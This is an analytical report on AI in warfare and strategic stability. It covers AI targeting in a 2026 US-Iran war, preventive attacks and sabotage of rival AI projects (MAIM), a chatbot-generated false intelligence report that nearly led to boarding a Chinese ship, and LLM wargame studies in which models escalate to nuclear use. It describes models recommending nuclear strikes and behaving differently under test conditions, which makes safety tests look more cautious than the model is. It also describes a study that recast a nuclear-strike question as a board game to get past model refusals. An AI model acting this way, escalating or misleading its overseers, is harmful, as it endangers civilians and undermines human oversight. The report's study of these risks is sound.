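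In the war in Ukraine, a fivefold improvement in one weapon has not given either side a breakthrough. Russia gained less than 1 per cent of Ukraine's territory in each of 2024 and 2025. At the end of 2025 it held about a fifth of the country, but it had failed to take Kyiv or replace the government. Each side copied the other's equipment or found a way around it, which suggests that AI gives the most leverage when only one side has it.

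### The American war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 comes closer to that situation. American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes how Maven turns a threat on the map into a list of options for striking it. Anthropic's Claude worked inside Maven. According to a Washington Post report relayed by India TV's *How US military used AI to attack Iran and hit 1,000 targets*, Claude helped to identify targets, rank them by importance and assess the damage afterwards.

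O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 within a month. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. By July, the American commander in the region had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

Trump said his military aims were to destroy Iran's missiles, eliminate its navy and prevent it from getting a nuclear weapon (Goel, 2026, *Trump says Iran war is 'effectively over'*). On 6 March he also demanded unconditional surrender and an acceptable new leader. Geo News' *Has Trump achieved his goals in the war with Iran?* (2026) compared these aims with the results in June, when the United States and Iran had a preliminary deal. The table combines that account with later reports.

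| American aim | What force achieved | What Iran still did or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the missiles | A third of the arsenal destroyed in the first month, and perhaps another third damaged, destroyed or buried | Fired at Kuwait, Bahrain and Israel in June |
| Eliminate the navy | 161 ships destroyed | Kept most shipping out of the Strait of Hormuz with mines, drones and speedboats |
| Prevent a nuclear weapon | Bombed an enrichment site | Remained less than a year from a weapon, by an American estimate in May, and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
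| End support for armed groups abroad | Groups weaker, largely because of earlier Israeli attacks | Showed no willingness to stop |
| Surrender under a new leader | Supreme leader killed | Replaced him with his son and did not surrender |

Diplomacy was also unsuccessful. Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026) records that Iran rejected a reported 15-point American peace plan in April and answered with ten points. In June the two governments signed a memorandum to end the fighting, reopen the strait and negotiate for 60 days, but it expired without a settlement. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports that on 4 December Iran's top security official said the strait would stay closed until the United States met seven conditions. The US navy was blockading Iranian ports and had turned back 163 ships. Oil still cost over 30 per cent more than before the war, and Trump said he no longer needed a deal.

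Iran has not published its full list of conditions. Asharq Al-Awsat's *بزشكيان يريد «حلاً سلمياً»... و«الحرس» يلوح بتوسيع الهجمات* (2026) reports that the list appears to include an end to sanctions, compensation and a guarantee against further attacks. The guarantee raises the kind of commitment problem Fearon described. American and Israeli forces bombed Iran in June 2025 and again eight months later, and better targeting makes a promise not to attack again harder to believe.

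Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Maven could help find a missile launcher, but it could not make Iran's rulers accept terms they thought would end their rule. Iran also did not need to win a battle, because a few mines and drones could frighten ship owners. High energy prices hurt Trump's party, which lost both houses of Congress in November.

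Faster targeting also had a downside. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. According to media reports citing American officials, the causes were outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not released its own findings. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that if AI simply copies the way armed forces already work, it can speed up errors that come from unchallenged assumptions.

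The war is a poor test of what AI can do, because the United States had far better aircraft and missiles than Iran and would have controlled the sky without AI, as it did over Iraq in 1991. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss how Maven performed, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 13,000 targets analysts would have found without it. AI may have saved American lives without changing the political result. It may also have made the war more likely, if it led leaders to expect a quick victory. Measuring its effect would require several wars with similar aims and opponents, some fought with AI and some without, and those do not exist.

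The aims of the war also matter, because air attacks alone have rarely forced a government to surrender, and the United States did not invade. A superintelligence that could run an occupation with millions of robots would be very different from software that ranks targets. The war is therefore good evidence that faster strikes are not enough to make a government yield, but weak evidence about the systems that people have in mind when they expect a decisive lead.

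### Who is most exposed

States without nuclear weapons have the most to fear from a direct attack, and Iran's leaders may have drawn that conclusion. The New Indian Express' *The war that has not been won by anyone* reports that on 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose Iran's supreme leader, called for a review of defence doctrine and a possible withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Before the bombing in 2025, inspectors had estimated that Iran held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. The attacks have left it unclear what happened to that uranium.

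A state that depends on foreign AI can lose part of its defence without being attacked. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine during a dispute over peace talks, and resumed about a week later when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. European countries are richer and safer than Ukraine, but Negele and colleagues estimate that Europe hosts 5 per cent of the world's AI computing infrastructure and that its AI companies are 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. They fear that Europe will have to choose between depending deeply on foreign systems and declining economically relative to its rivals.

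Even the US government has worried about losing access to a supplier's model. India TV relayed a report suggesting that if Anthropic told the armed forces to stop using Claude, the government might use its legal powers to keep the system running until it had a replacement. A government that rents its AI from a foreign company has no such power over the supplier.

Small neighbours are in the weakest position when the stronger state wants a limited piece of land, since it can seize the land before anyone else responds and hold it with short supply lines. Armenia's defeat fits this description. Distance protected Iran from occupation but not from bombing. If a small country relies on its neighbour for trade or energy, the neighbour may not need to fight at all. Sechser and Fuhrmann list South Africa's 1985 threat against Lesotho, over its support for the African National Congress (ANC), as a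 failure. But in January 1986 South Africa blockaded Lesotho, which it surrounds. Within three weeks Lesotho's army had overthrown the government, and the new rulers expelled members of the ANC.

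## Would a state attack to stop a rival's lead in AI?

Once South Africa had closed the border, Lesotho's government had no good options left. A government that expects to become that weak in a few years may prefer a preventive war while it still has a fair chance of winning. The same fear could lead to smaller attacks, such as hacking or bombing the data centres where a rival trains its AI.

### What waiting costs

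Suppose states A and B dispute a good worth 1 a year. Governments care more about this year than the next, so let each year's benefit count for 0.9 times as much as the previous year's. Holding the good forever is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A war would permanently settle who holds it. B has an even chance of winning today, but A is about to finish an AI system that will cut B's chance to 0.2 from next year.

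If B attacks now, it can expect 5 minus its losses from the war. If it waits, the most A can offer this year is the whole good, worth 1. Next year A will be stronger and will leave B only what B could get by fighting then. That is 2 minus B's losses, or 0 if the losses would exceed 2, because B can always give up the good without a fight. B values next year's payoff at only 0.9 times the same payoff today.

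| Cost of war to B | Value of attacking now | Best value of waiting | B's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.9 | Attack |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Attack |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Attack |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | Wait |

When war costs 1, B attacks even though a better deal exists for both sides. If A could commit to leaving B a third of the good every year starting next year, B would do as well by waiting as by fighting, and A would do better. But nothing would hold A to that commitment once it is stronger.

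Nuclear weapons deter attack by increasing the expected losses from war. Suppose B would lose 1 in an ordinary war and a further 100 in a nuclear war, ten times what the good is worth. A 3 per cent chance that the war turns nuclear adds 3 to B's expected losses, enough to make attacking no longer worthwhile. Leaders who expect to lose power altogether might accept more risk. If they cared about little beyond their own survival and put the extra loss at only 20, they would accept a nuclear risk of up to 15 per cent.

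B's decision also depends on how likely it thinks the shift is. If B thinks the chance is 50 per cent, it gains from attacking only if the war would cost less than about 3.2, instead of 4. At 30 per cent, the limit is 2.3. At 10 per cent, B does better to wait even if the war would cost nothing, because attacking would give up a good year now to prevent something that probably won't happen.

### Preventing a monopoly and preserving one

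Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, apply this kind of reasoning to AGI, which they define as AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. They look at how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The example above treated conflict as inevitable by assuming that A would use its strength to take everything it could. If B thought A would probably leave it alone, waiting would look much better.

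The danger of an attack is greatest if leaders expect AGI to give whoever gets it first explosive growth and a lasting military advantage. Clark (2025), one of Anthropic's founders, notes in his newsletter *Import AI 430* that if AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, states that are behind have less reason to attack because they can hope to catch up.

Burdette and Demelash conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. The revised version of their paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion about preventive attacks in general. These are judgements about scenarios, since no state has had AGI. Burdette and three other researchers were similarly doubtful about war in a 2025 article for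 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

The model helps explain why the leading state might be the more dangerous one. Suppose A already has the AI system and a 0.8 chance of winning a war, but B will have its own system next year, which will return A's chance to 0.5. For A, attacking now is worth 8 minus the cost of war, which is better than waiting if the cost is below 7. When B faced a fall of the same size, from 0.5 to 0.2, attacking was better only if the cost was below 4. A will accept a higher cost because it expects to gain more from a war now.

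A would probably also suffer less in the war, because it could use the new technology to fight it. A also knows what the technology can do, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to rely on a forecast. But a state with a monopoly has other ways to protect it, such as cutting off a rival's supply of chips. If its AI were decisive, it might be able to get its way by threats alone.

Burdette and Demelash's result suggests that a possible American attack on a Chinese AI programme that was about to catch up deserves at least as much attention as a Chinese or Russian attack on American data centres. People usually worry about the latter because the United States leads in AI.

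### The record of attacks on nuclear programmes

The closest precedent is what states did when a rival was about to get nuclear weapons. These are the best-known cases since 1945 in which an outside power attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered it.

| Target | Who considered an attack | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | United States | Raised the matter with Moscow, then decided against it |
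| China, 1969 | Soviet Union | Asked how Washington would react to a strike, then did not attack |
| Iraq, 1981 | Israel | Bombed the Osirak reactor |
| North Korea, 1994 | United States | Planned strikes on the Yongbyon site, then signed a deal |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel | Destroyed a reactor |
| Iran, 2025 | Israel and the United States | Bombed enrichment sites |

The list leaves out the many programmes that nobody came close to attacking. All nine states that have nuclear weapons today built them without any outsider bombing their facilities first. Preventive attacks have therefore been rare, even though nobody doubted the military value of nuclear weapons.

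Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when their nuclear sites were bombed, and no great power was ready to fight for them. No state bombed the nuclear sites of China, which had a few nuclear weapons by 1969, or of North Korea, which could shell Seoul. The United States and China could both answer an attack on their data centres with nuclear weapons, so they are much closer to these last two cases.

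American officials in the 1960s also doubted that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, reached that conclusion in 1964, and that September President Johnson's advisers decided to let the Chinese test go ahead. China tested its first bomb a month later. The officials were right that China would remain much weaker than the United States for decades. If they had expected Chinese power to leap ahead in a year or two, as some people expect of a state with superintelligence, they might have chosen differently.

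Hostility matters as well as power. In a 2010 paper, the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied every attack on foreign nuclear facilities between 1941 and 2000, and those that governments considered. States were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if they had fought the target before, if the target was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policies. This fits Burdette and Demelash's point about whether leaders see conflict as inevitable.

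The attacks did not always work. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the bombing of Osirak led Saddam Hussein to start a secret weapons programme that was harder to find. The computer worm Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly built, broke about 1,000 of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium.

Lee's *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examines twelve shifts in the balance of power between great powers from 1860 to 1945. Lee argues that war is likely if the declining state has a manoeuvre strategy, which aims for a quick victory through speed and surprise, and that the shift passes peacefully if the state expects a slow war of attrition. This theory correctly predicted the outcome in the large majority of cases. But twelve cases is a small sample, and the causation may run the other way, because a government that already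 wants a war has good reason to plan for a quick one.

If Lee is right, leaders would be most tempted to attack an AI project if they thought one night of hacking or a few missiles could end it. They could be wrong, as German leaders were in 1914, when their plan for a quick victory over France failed within weeks. German leaders also wanted Russia to mobilise first, so that Russia would be blamed. A state that attacked to stop a rival's AI would have the same reason to claim another motive, perhaps during a crisis over Taiwan.

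### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that threats of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* they proposed a system called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of nuclear strategy. Each great power would watch the others' AI projects. If one made a bid for superintelligence, its rivals would start with secret sabotage, such as corrupting its training runs. They could then move on to open cyberattacks on its data centres and power plants, and finally to bombing. Because every government would know this, none could expect a solo bid to succeed.

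Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of punishment after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Because the aim is to stop the project, not to punish, they think MAIM can work even if the victim never finds out who was responsible. They describe it as a stopgap for some years, until states can agree on something more stable.

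Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* breaks the prediction into three claims and gives a probability for each, using an example in which the United States leads in AI.

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
- If so, China will sabotage American AI enough to delay it by at least six months (60 per cent).
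- If China does that, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 per cent. The result is sensitive to each guess. It would be 51 per cent if each claim had an 80 per cent chance, and about 13 per cent if each had a 50 per cent chance. Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because Russia has no hope of keeping up in AI by itself.

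Critics have attacked nearly every part of the scheme. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that it lacks a clear threshold. Everyone can recognise a nuclear launch, but AI improves in small steps, so a government could keep advancing without ever giving its rivals an obvious moment to act. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the moment comes when a huge fleet of AI systems starts to design the next generation without human help. They also think vague limits can deter. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure without saying how bad the attack would have to be, and no one has used hacking to take down the American power grid.

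The proposed threshold may be hard to spot in practice because researchers are handing over their work to AI gradually. An outsider would have to judge when they had handed over the last important decision, and people inside the company might not agree on the date.

A state may also struggle to see what a rival is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the scheme's inventors admit. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a state might hide data centres underground or spread training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily, and that security at most AI companies is poor enough for foreign spies to see inside. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the scheme assumes outsiders can detect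 some level of AI, and that stopping a project at that level would be enough to prevent superintelligence.

David Abecassis, another critic, thinks the final burst of progress could take only days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months or years. Spies would have a fair chance of noticing a burst that lasted a year, but almost no chance of noticing one that lasted a week.

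A rival could also copy a model instead of sabotaging it. Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model today. In the earlier example, if theft kept B's chance of winning at 0.45 when it would otherwise fall to 0.2, B would have no reason to attack even if war cost nothing. But a stolen model is less useful to a country without the chips to run many copies, and Delaney doubts that China could stay competitive through theft alone.

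A developer can also limit the damage from sabotage by keeping copies of a model's weights in several places. Destroying one data centre might then only force the developer to continue elsewhere. Wildeford and Delaney add that the owner can rebuild the data centre. Delaney suggests that a saboteur might do more damage by inserting hidden faults, or just by claiming to have done so, because the victim might no longer trust its own AI with military work.

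Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state would lose its AI programme whether it gave in or defied the threat, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is still useful if it makes racing slower and more expensive, and that a state that pressed on would reveal its intentions. Their reply is reasonable, but it implies that MAIM may only delay a determined state.

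MAIM's most dangerous weakness is that sabotage could start the war it was supposed to prevent. In 2018 the United States said it might use nuclear weapons in response to some very damaging non-nuclear attacks, and Wildeford and Delaney think these could include a cyberattack. They suspect that Chinese leaders might risk American domination rather than nuclear war. If so, China would not carry out its threat of sabotage, and American leaders might guess as much. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race towards superintelligence creates this danger in any case, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it. They are probably right that a race would be dangerous even without MAIM, but public threats may make it harder for a government to back down.

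### What leaders appear to believe

All of this depends on what leaders think AI can do, as Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Even if no AI could enable a successful first strike on a nuclear power, a state might still attack if it feared a rival was close to having one that could.

Some official bodies in the US take the idea of a race to AGI seriously. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In the CNAS report on AGI and the superpowers, Jacob Stokes advises the government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Stokes also wrote that if China made a surprise breakthrough, Washington should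 consider military strikes on the data centres involved, possibly before the system was finished. This is a think tank proposal, not government policy, but it shows that American specialists are openly discussing preventive attack.

The evidence on how much China prioritises AGI is mixed. Stokes compares several ways of reading Chinese policy and concludes that each is partly right. AGI is becoming a higher priority for the government, but it does not guide Chinese AI in the way it guides Silicon Valley, and perhaps never will. The government's August 2025 plan focuses on AI adoption, with a target of 90 per cent by 2030. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so some documents that seem to be about AGI may be about ordinary software.

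Chinese companies are more ambitious. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said the company's goal is AGI. But in January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones.

Some Chinese military thinkers have considered AGI in much the same way as American ones. In January 2025 the armed forces' official newspaper, *PLA Daily*, published an article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of China's National Defense University. Hu, a former major general, designed the armed forces' first large computer war-gaming system. Rong and Hu wrote that AGI would reduce the misjudgements that lead to war but could also make leaders overconfident. They warned that it could favour the attacker so strongly that striking first became the best defence, and urged readers to prepare for a surprise attack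 by an enemy's AGI.

The article makes it hard to argue that the idea has never reached senior Chinese officers, but a single article does not show what Xi Jinping thinks. Later Chinese military writing has turned to practical matters such as buying and using DeepSeek's models, though outsiders know little about what the armed forces discuss in private.

Chinese leaders may also see a private American company's plan to build superintelligence as a government plan, even if nobody in Washington ordered it. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research that found Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, by treating the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

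Leaders' disbelief in AI's power may currently be one of the stronger protections against a preventive attack. As Clark points out, this puts people who warn about AI in an awkward position, because persuading leaders that AI is immensely powerful could make them more willing to attack. Keeping quiet is also risky. Rendall and colleagues note that the same disbelief is likely to make leaders underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. Disbelief could also vanish quickly if an AI system did something alarming, and governments would then have to decide in a hurry.

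### Making an attack less tempting

Mueller describes three kinds of remedy. A state can protect its AI projects so that an attack is unlikely to work, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals so that they see less need to attack. Threats are least reliable against secret sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish. A missile strike leaves little doubt about who fired, but a fire at a power station or the death of a researcher may look like an accident.

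Burdette and Demelash favour protection through several dispersed and hardened data centres instead of a few vital ones. In the earlier example, B loses about 3 when its chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of preventing that fall, B would accept losses of up to about 2.4 to carry it out. If hardening cuts the chance of success to 20 per cent, B would accept losses of only about 0.6.

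Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, think states should avoid hardening that rivals would see as a drastic escalation, since each side feels safer if it knows it could still stop the other. They warn that a country such as Russia might turn to all-out preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' AI. For people who prefer MAIM to an American race, Delaney similarly recommends building data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and not making their computer security too strong.

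Leaving data centres vulnerable and hardening them both carry risks. Leaving them vulnerable makes sabotage more likely, including by a government that has misread the evidence about a rival's progress. Hardening them takes years, and a rival that sees the work begin may attack before it is finished. Hardening is safest if it starts early, while nobody thinks a decisive lead is close.

The third approach is reassurance, and *Demonstrating Restraint* sets out how the United States could provide it. The country could make promises that it would suffer for breaking, such as public commitments that would damage its reputation if it went back on them. It could also make it very difficult to use AI to threaten a rival's survival. For example, developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern how an AI model behaves.

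The paper acknowledges two difficulties. A penalty that looks large today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger, so an aggressive government could pretend to be restrained and then break its word. Leaders also change, so even a rival that completely trusted the current president could not know who would hold office when the technology arrived, or how much having power would change that person.

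But B does not have to be certain that A will keep its promise. Suppose A promises to leave B half the good every year from next year on, which is worth 5 to B if A keeps the promise. If A breaks it, B is left with 1. When war costs 1, B does better to wait as long as it thinks there is at least a 58 per cent chance that A will keep its word. B may also be unsure whether a decisive lead is possible, whether A will get one, or whether A would abuse it. If B gave each of these an even chance and thought they were unrelated, it would put the chance of all three at one in eight. In the model, B would then do better to wait even if war cost nothing.

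*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, put more weight on resilience. They advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop countermeasures to new weapons that a rival might build with AI, rather than stake everything on winning the race to AGI or try to slow it. If each state can survive coming second, it has less reason to attack in order to come first. The Cold War superpowers made themselves safer in a similar way, by building nuclear forces that could survive an attack. The strategy is less convincing if AI advances too fast for anyone to develop the countermeasures in time.

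*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to ask whether the United States and China could cooperate. In the simplest version, both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each is better off sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Suppose cooperation gives both 3 and mutual sabotage gives both 1, while a state that sabotages a cooperative rival gets 4 and leaves the rival with 0. Sabotage then leaves a state one point better off whether its rival cooperates or sabotages. Root finds that adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike makes matters worse.

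Cooperation becomes possible when Root adds dangers that threaten both countries, such as terrorists misusing AI or developers losing control of it. In the same example, suppose these dangers lower both states' payoffs by 2 whenever either one refuses to cooperate. A state with a cooperative rival now gets 3 if it cooperates and 2 if it betrays the rival, so it prefers to cooperate as well. But if it expects the rival to sabotage it, it can expect minus 2 from cooperating and minus 1 from sabotage. Shared danger therefore turns the game into the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described.

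Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026, which led by September to a regular dialogue between their governments. If a data centre failed and its owner suspected sabotage, the planned channel for reporting serious incidents might prevent retaliation by allowing a quick explanation. It would do little to reassure a government that believed it was about to fall hopelessly behind. To reassure that government, the two sides would have to discuss what the winner of the race would be free to do to the loser.

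## Do AI advice and automated weapons make crises more dangerous?

Bombing a rival's data centre is a deliberate attack, but states can also come close to fighting by mistake. This can happen when officials believe a false report, have no time to check it, or send a drone where they would not have sent a pilot. AI can make each of these more likely.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the American war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated through the US armed forces that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before officials discovered that the report was wrong. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

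The error began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command gave a chatbot intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, and sent it out. Officers are used to trusting reports in this format because it normally means that a trained person has weighed the evidence, but here the conclusion came from AI.

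All four of CNN's sources said the armed forces moved towards intercepting the ship. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board and that aircraft were already in the air, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that a chatbot had helped to produce it, and called the operation off. None of the published accounts explains why they looked again, so it is unclear whether a routine check caught the error or someone happened to be suspicious.

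The sources were all anonymous, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the region, did not immediately respond to questions, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). A Defense Department official neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports and is committed to verifying its intelligence rigorously.

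One source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but China might only have protested. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, and American warships followed it for weeks. Inspectors in Saudi Arabia found none, so intelligence agencies could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. China had agreed to that inspection, though, and armed Americans boarding a ship by force in the middle of a war could easily have led to shooting.

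AI can still make such mistakes more frequent, because it can check so many more ships. Suppose one ship in 1,000 carries nuclear components, and a program flags 95 per cent of those ships but also 1 per cent of the others. If it checks 100,000 ships, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 999, so only about 9 per cent of its alarms are correct. A human analyst with the same error rates would have the same share of false alarms, but could never check 100,000 ships.

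The armed forces therefore need a reliable way to check alarms. US officials told CNN that different parts of the military and intelligence agencies use different tools, with no common rules for verifying what AI produces. The Defense Department's own AI platform has had more than 1.3 million users, according to Good Morning America. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI adds to the pressure on analysts to work fast, and that younger analysts may trust it too readily. A 2024 experiment by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn partly supports the concern about trust. They asked 9,000 people in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from an AI or a human adviser. People who knew a little about AI tended to trust it too much, while those with the least experience were slightly wary of it.

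Better software could also prevent some errors. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times report on the strike that hit a girls' school in Minab. Investigators found that the armed forces had missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and that their computer systems did not exchange information. A system that matched such notes to target lists might have saved the children. In the ship's case, by contrast, the chatbot created the false information.

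### Language models in simulated crises

Officials who ask a chatbot what a ship is carrying may also ask it what to do next. Researchers have had language models play state leaders in a crisis to find out what advice those officials might get.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, was one of the first such studies and used invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably. Some started arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

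Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a tournament with newer models, though stronger ones have appeared since. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, totalling 329 turns, as leaders of two invented nuclear superpowers. Every turn, each side predicted the other's move, announced its intentions and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew.

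In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. The table gives the share of games in which each model reached at least a given level.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic nuclear strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

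Gemini chose all-out war once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident turned a lesser nuclear action into all-out war. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing. When one side took a nuclear action, even a threat, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when there was a deadline. It lost every game without one and seldom used nuclear weapons in those games. In games with a deadline, it used nuclear weapons every time and won 75 per cent. The deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios. Still, a safety test without a deadline could make a model look more cautious than it is.

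The rules probably explain some of the aggression. Every game had a winner, and in some scenarios the model was told that its opportunity might never come again. A model that treated the exercise as a game to win would have had little reason to concede anything.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, tested single decisions instead. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios, about half of them on crisis escalation. They varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of answers but threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

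These results look very different from Payne's, partly because Payne measured the share of games that included a nuclear attack, while Jensen and colleagues measured the share of answers that chose one. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, 48 per cent of games would include at least one. Payne's figure was 95 per cent, so the contest itself must also have made the models more likely to choose a nuclear attack.

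Jensen and colleagues also found that the advice was inconsistent. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, and in 24 per cent of cases the answers mixed nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. An official who asked only once would not see this inconsistency. The models chose nuclear threats or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, against 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may partly reflect real differences in policy, as some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

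The language a model works in can also change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a country that could destroy a defenceless opponent without any risk. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a further test with the prompt kept in English, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent presented the scenario as a board game because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. The game made launching the winning move and did not mention civilians.

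Prompts can also make models more careful. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) repeated an earlier wargame with two simple, non-technical changes, and the models escalated much less. A government could therefore reduce the danger by testing its prompts as well as its models, provided every office uses the tested versions.

Fewer studies compare models with people. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put models and national security experts through the same wargame, about a crisis between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, depending on how the simulation was set up, and could not reproduce the effects of players' backgrounds and preferences. Jensen and colleagues have no human answers for comparison, and Payne's tournament had no human players.

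Older games with human players suggest that experts are more cautious than Payne's models. The political scientist Reid Pauly examined 26 wargames that American officials and officers played between 1958 and 1972, and found that the players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even against countries that had none. The public may be less reluctant. In a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, a majority of Americans approved of killing two million Iranian civilians in a nuclear strike to save 20,000 American soldiers. Human restraint therefore depends on who is deciding, and perhaps on how much they have thought about nuclear war.

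A game between models is good evidence of how those models respond to particular prompts, which is useful to a government choosing a model, but it is poor evidence of how governments would behave. Real leaders can consult allies, ask for more information or wait a day, and they and their families could die in the war. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. He also considers the possibility that people, too, might break the nuclear taboo under enough pressure, and that 80 years without nuclear use is too short a time to be sure they wouldn't.

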